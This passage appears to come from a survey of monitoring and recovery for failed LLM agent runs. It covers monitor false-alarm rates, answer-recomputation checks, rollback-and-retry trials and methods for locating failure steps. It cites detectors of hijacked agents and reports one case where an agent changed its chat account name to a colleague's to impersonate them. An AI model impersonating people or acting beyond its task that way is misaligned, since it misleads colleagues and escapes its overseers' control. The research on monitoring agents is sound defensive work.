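| 1% | 75% | 43% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 41% | 89% | 5% |

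Dubey, like Kumar and colleagues, keeps false alarms from building up over a run by setting the threshold on whole runs. But when failures are rare, most alarms can still be false. In one of Dubey's tests, where about half the runs failed, the monitor detected 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. With the same detection and false alarm rates, about 14% of its alarms would be correct if only 5% of runs failed. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that 25% of the alarms from their best combination of signals would be correct at that failure rate, and 6% if 1% of runs failed. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports 12 false alerts for every true one from a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, when attackers had hijacked 2% of runs.

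The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Repeating a read-only query does little harm, so a harness can tolerate many false alarms there. Stopping the agent does more harm. Kumar and colleagues calculated that stopping every flagged run, at a threshold with 10% false alarms, would lower the share of tasks solved from 80% to 72%.

Measuring a low false alarm rate also takes many healthy runs. Gao shows that an operator needs at least 59 independent healthy runs to set a threshold that, with 95% confidence, keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

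### Recomputing the answer from the tool results

Dubey also tested checks that need neither a threshold nor healthy runs for calibration. In these tasks, the agent had to compute a total from tool results. One check recomputes the total from the results the agent received, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. The first check is a parity relation between the answer and the tool results, although Dubey does not use that term.

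| Method | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 healthy runs |
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after studying failures in these runs, so they needed to be tested on new ones. In 120 new runs, the unchanged checks together detected 93% of failures, while the total alone detected 54%. The checks raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.6%.

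These tasks suited the checks because a program could recompute the answer and the necessary calls were known. Neither is true of an open-ended research question. The checks also rely on the tool results being right. If a tool returns a wrong price and the agent adds up the prices correctly, the wrong total still passes.

A third check compares each tool result with the forms the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of runs with one type of corrupted content, nearly always within one step of the corruption. Like a range check, it misses wrong values that are plausible.

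### Rolling back and trying again

When a check failed, Dubey's program returned the run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let the agent continue from there. The trial used 55 runs with wrong answers and repeated each type of repair three times.

| Added after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| An instruction to check again | 36% |
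| The check's finding, with its values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Resampling is the control, because a model that tries again may succeed by luck. After correction for the number of comparisons, only naming the failed check was clearly better than resampling. Supplying the answer did not help further, even though 26 of the 55 detailed messages contained the correct total. Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the share of correct answers from 52% to 73%. It did not turn any correct answers into wrong ones, because the checks had not flagged any correct answers.

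Arithmetic errors were the most common failure in these runs, so the agent often already had the facts it needed. Like any other retry, a rollback does not help when the tool is still broken. In a smaller trial of 25 runs, Dubey used the monitor's alarms to trigger retries. The retries fixed four of five goal changes but none of the other failures. Looping runs still failed, but they stopped after 10 steps instead of 30.

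Kumar and colleagues used alarms to call in a stronger model, which could correct the agent or make it plan again. This recovered 23 of 70 failed tasks, although some would probably have succeeded on any second attempt. Having the stronger model plan all 70 from the start also recovered 23, but the alarm version used the stronger model in only 38 of the runs.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimated how often a rollback, which restores the agents' earlier state, could fix a failed run. They had a language model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin. A rollback would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. A rollback also leaves changes to outside systems in place. In another run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague a question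 on the company chat. It changed the name on its own account to the colleague's instead of searching the directory. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the name back.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Identifying the step that caused a failure would help a harness choose where to restart. Naagarajan and Streif compared methods for identifying this step with simple rules that do not read the run. One such rule, always naming the last step, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time in three sets of customer-service runs. Every method they tested on these runs did worse.

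The rule's success comes from how the steps were labelled. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run and tested at every point whether the correct actions could still complete the task. In a larger collection, only 66 of 596 failures had a step after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. In most of the others, the agent had given up, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up, usually at the end of the run. Among 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, and random guessing was right 43% of the time.

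Some published methods do better than positional rules on other data. In 126 runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the right step 52% of the time, compared with 16% for always choosing the first step and 26% for always choosing the second. But on a separate set of 58 runs, the best result from the paper that introduced the benchmark was 9%, below the 12% for always choosing the last step.

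When an agent has merely given up, a harness may not need to find an earlier step. The correct actions could still complete the task from where the agent stopped, so the harness could tell the agent what is missing and let it continue.
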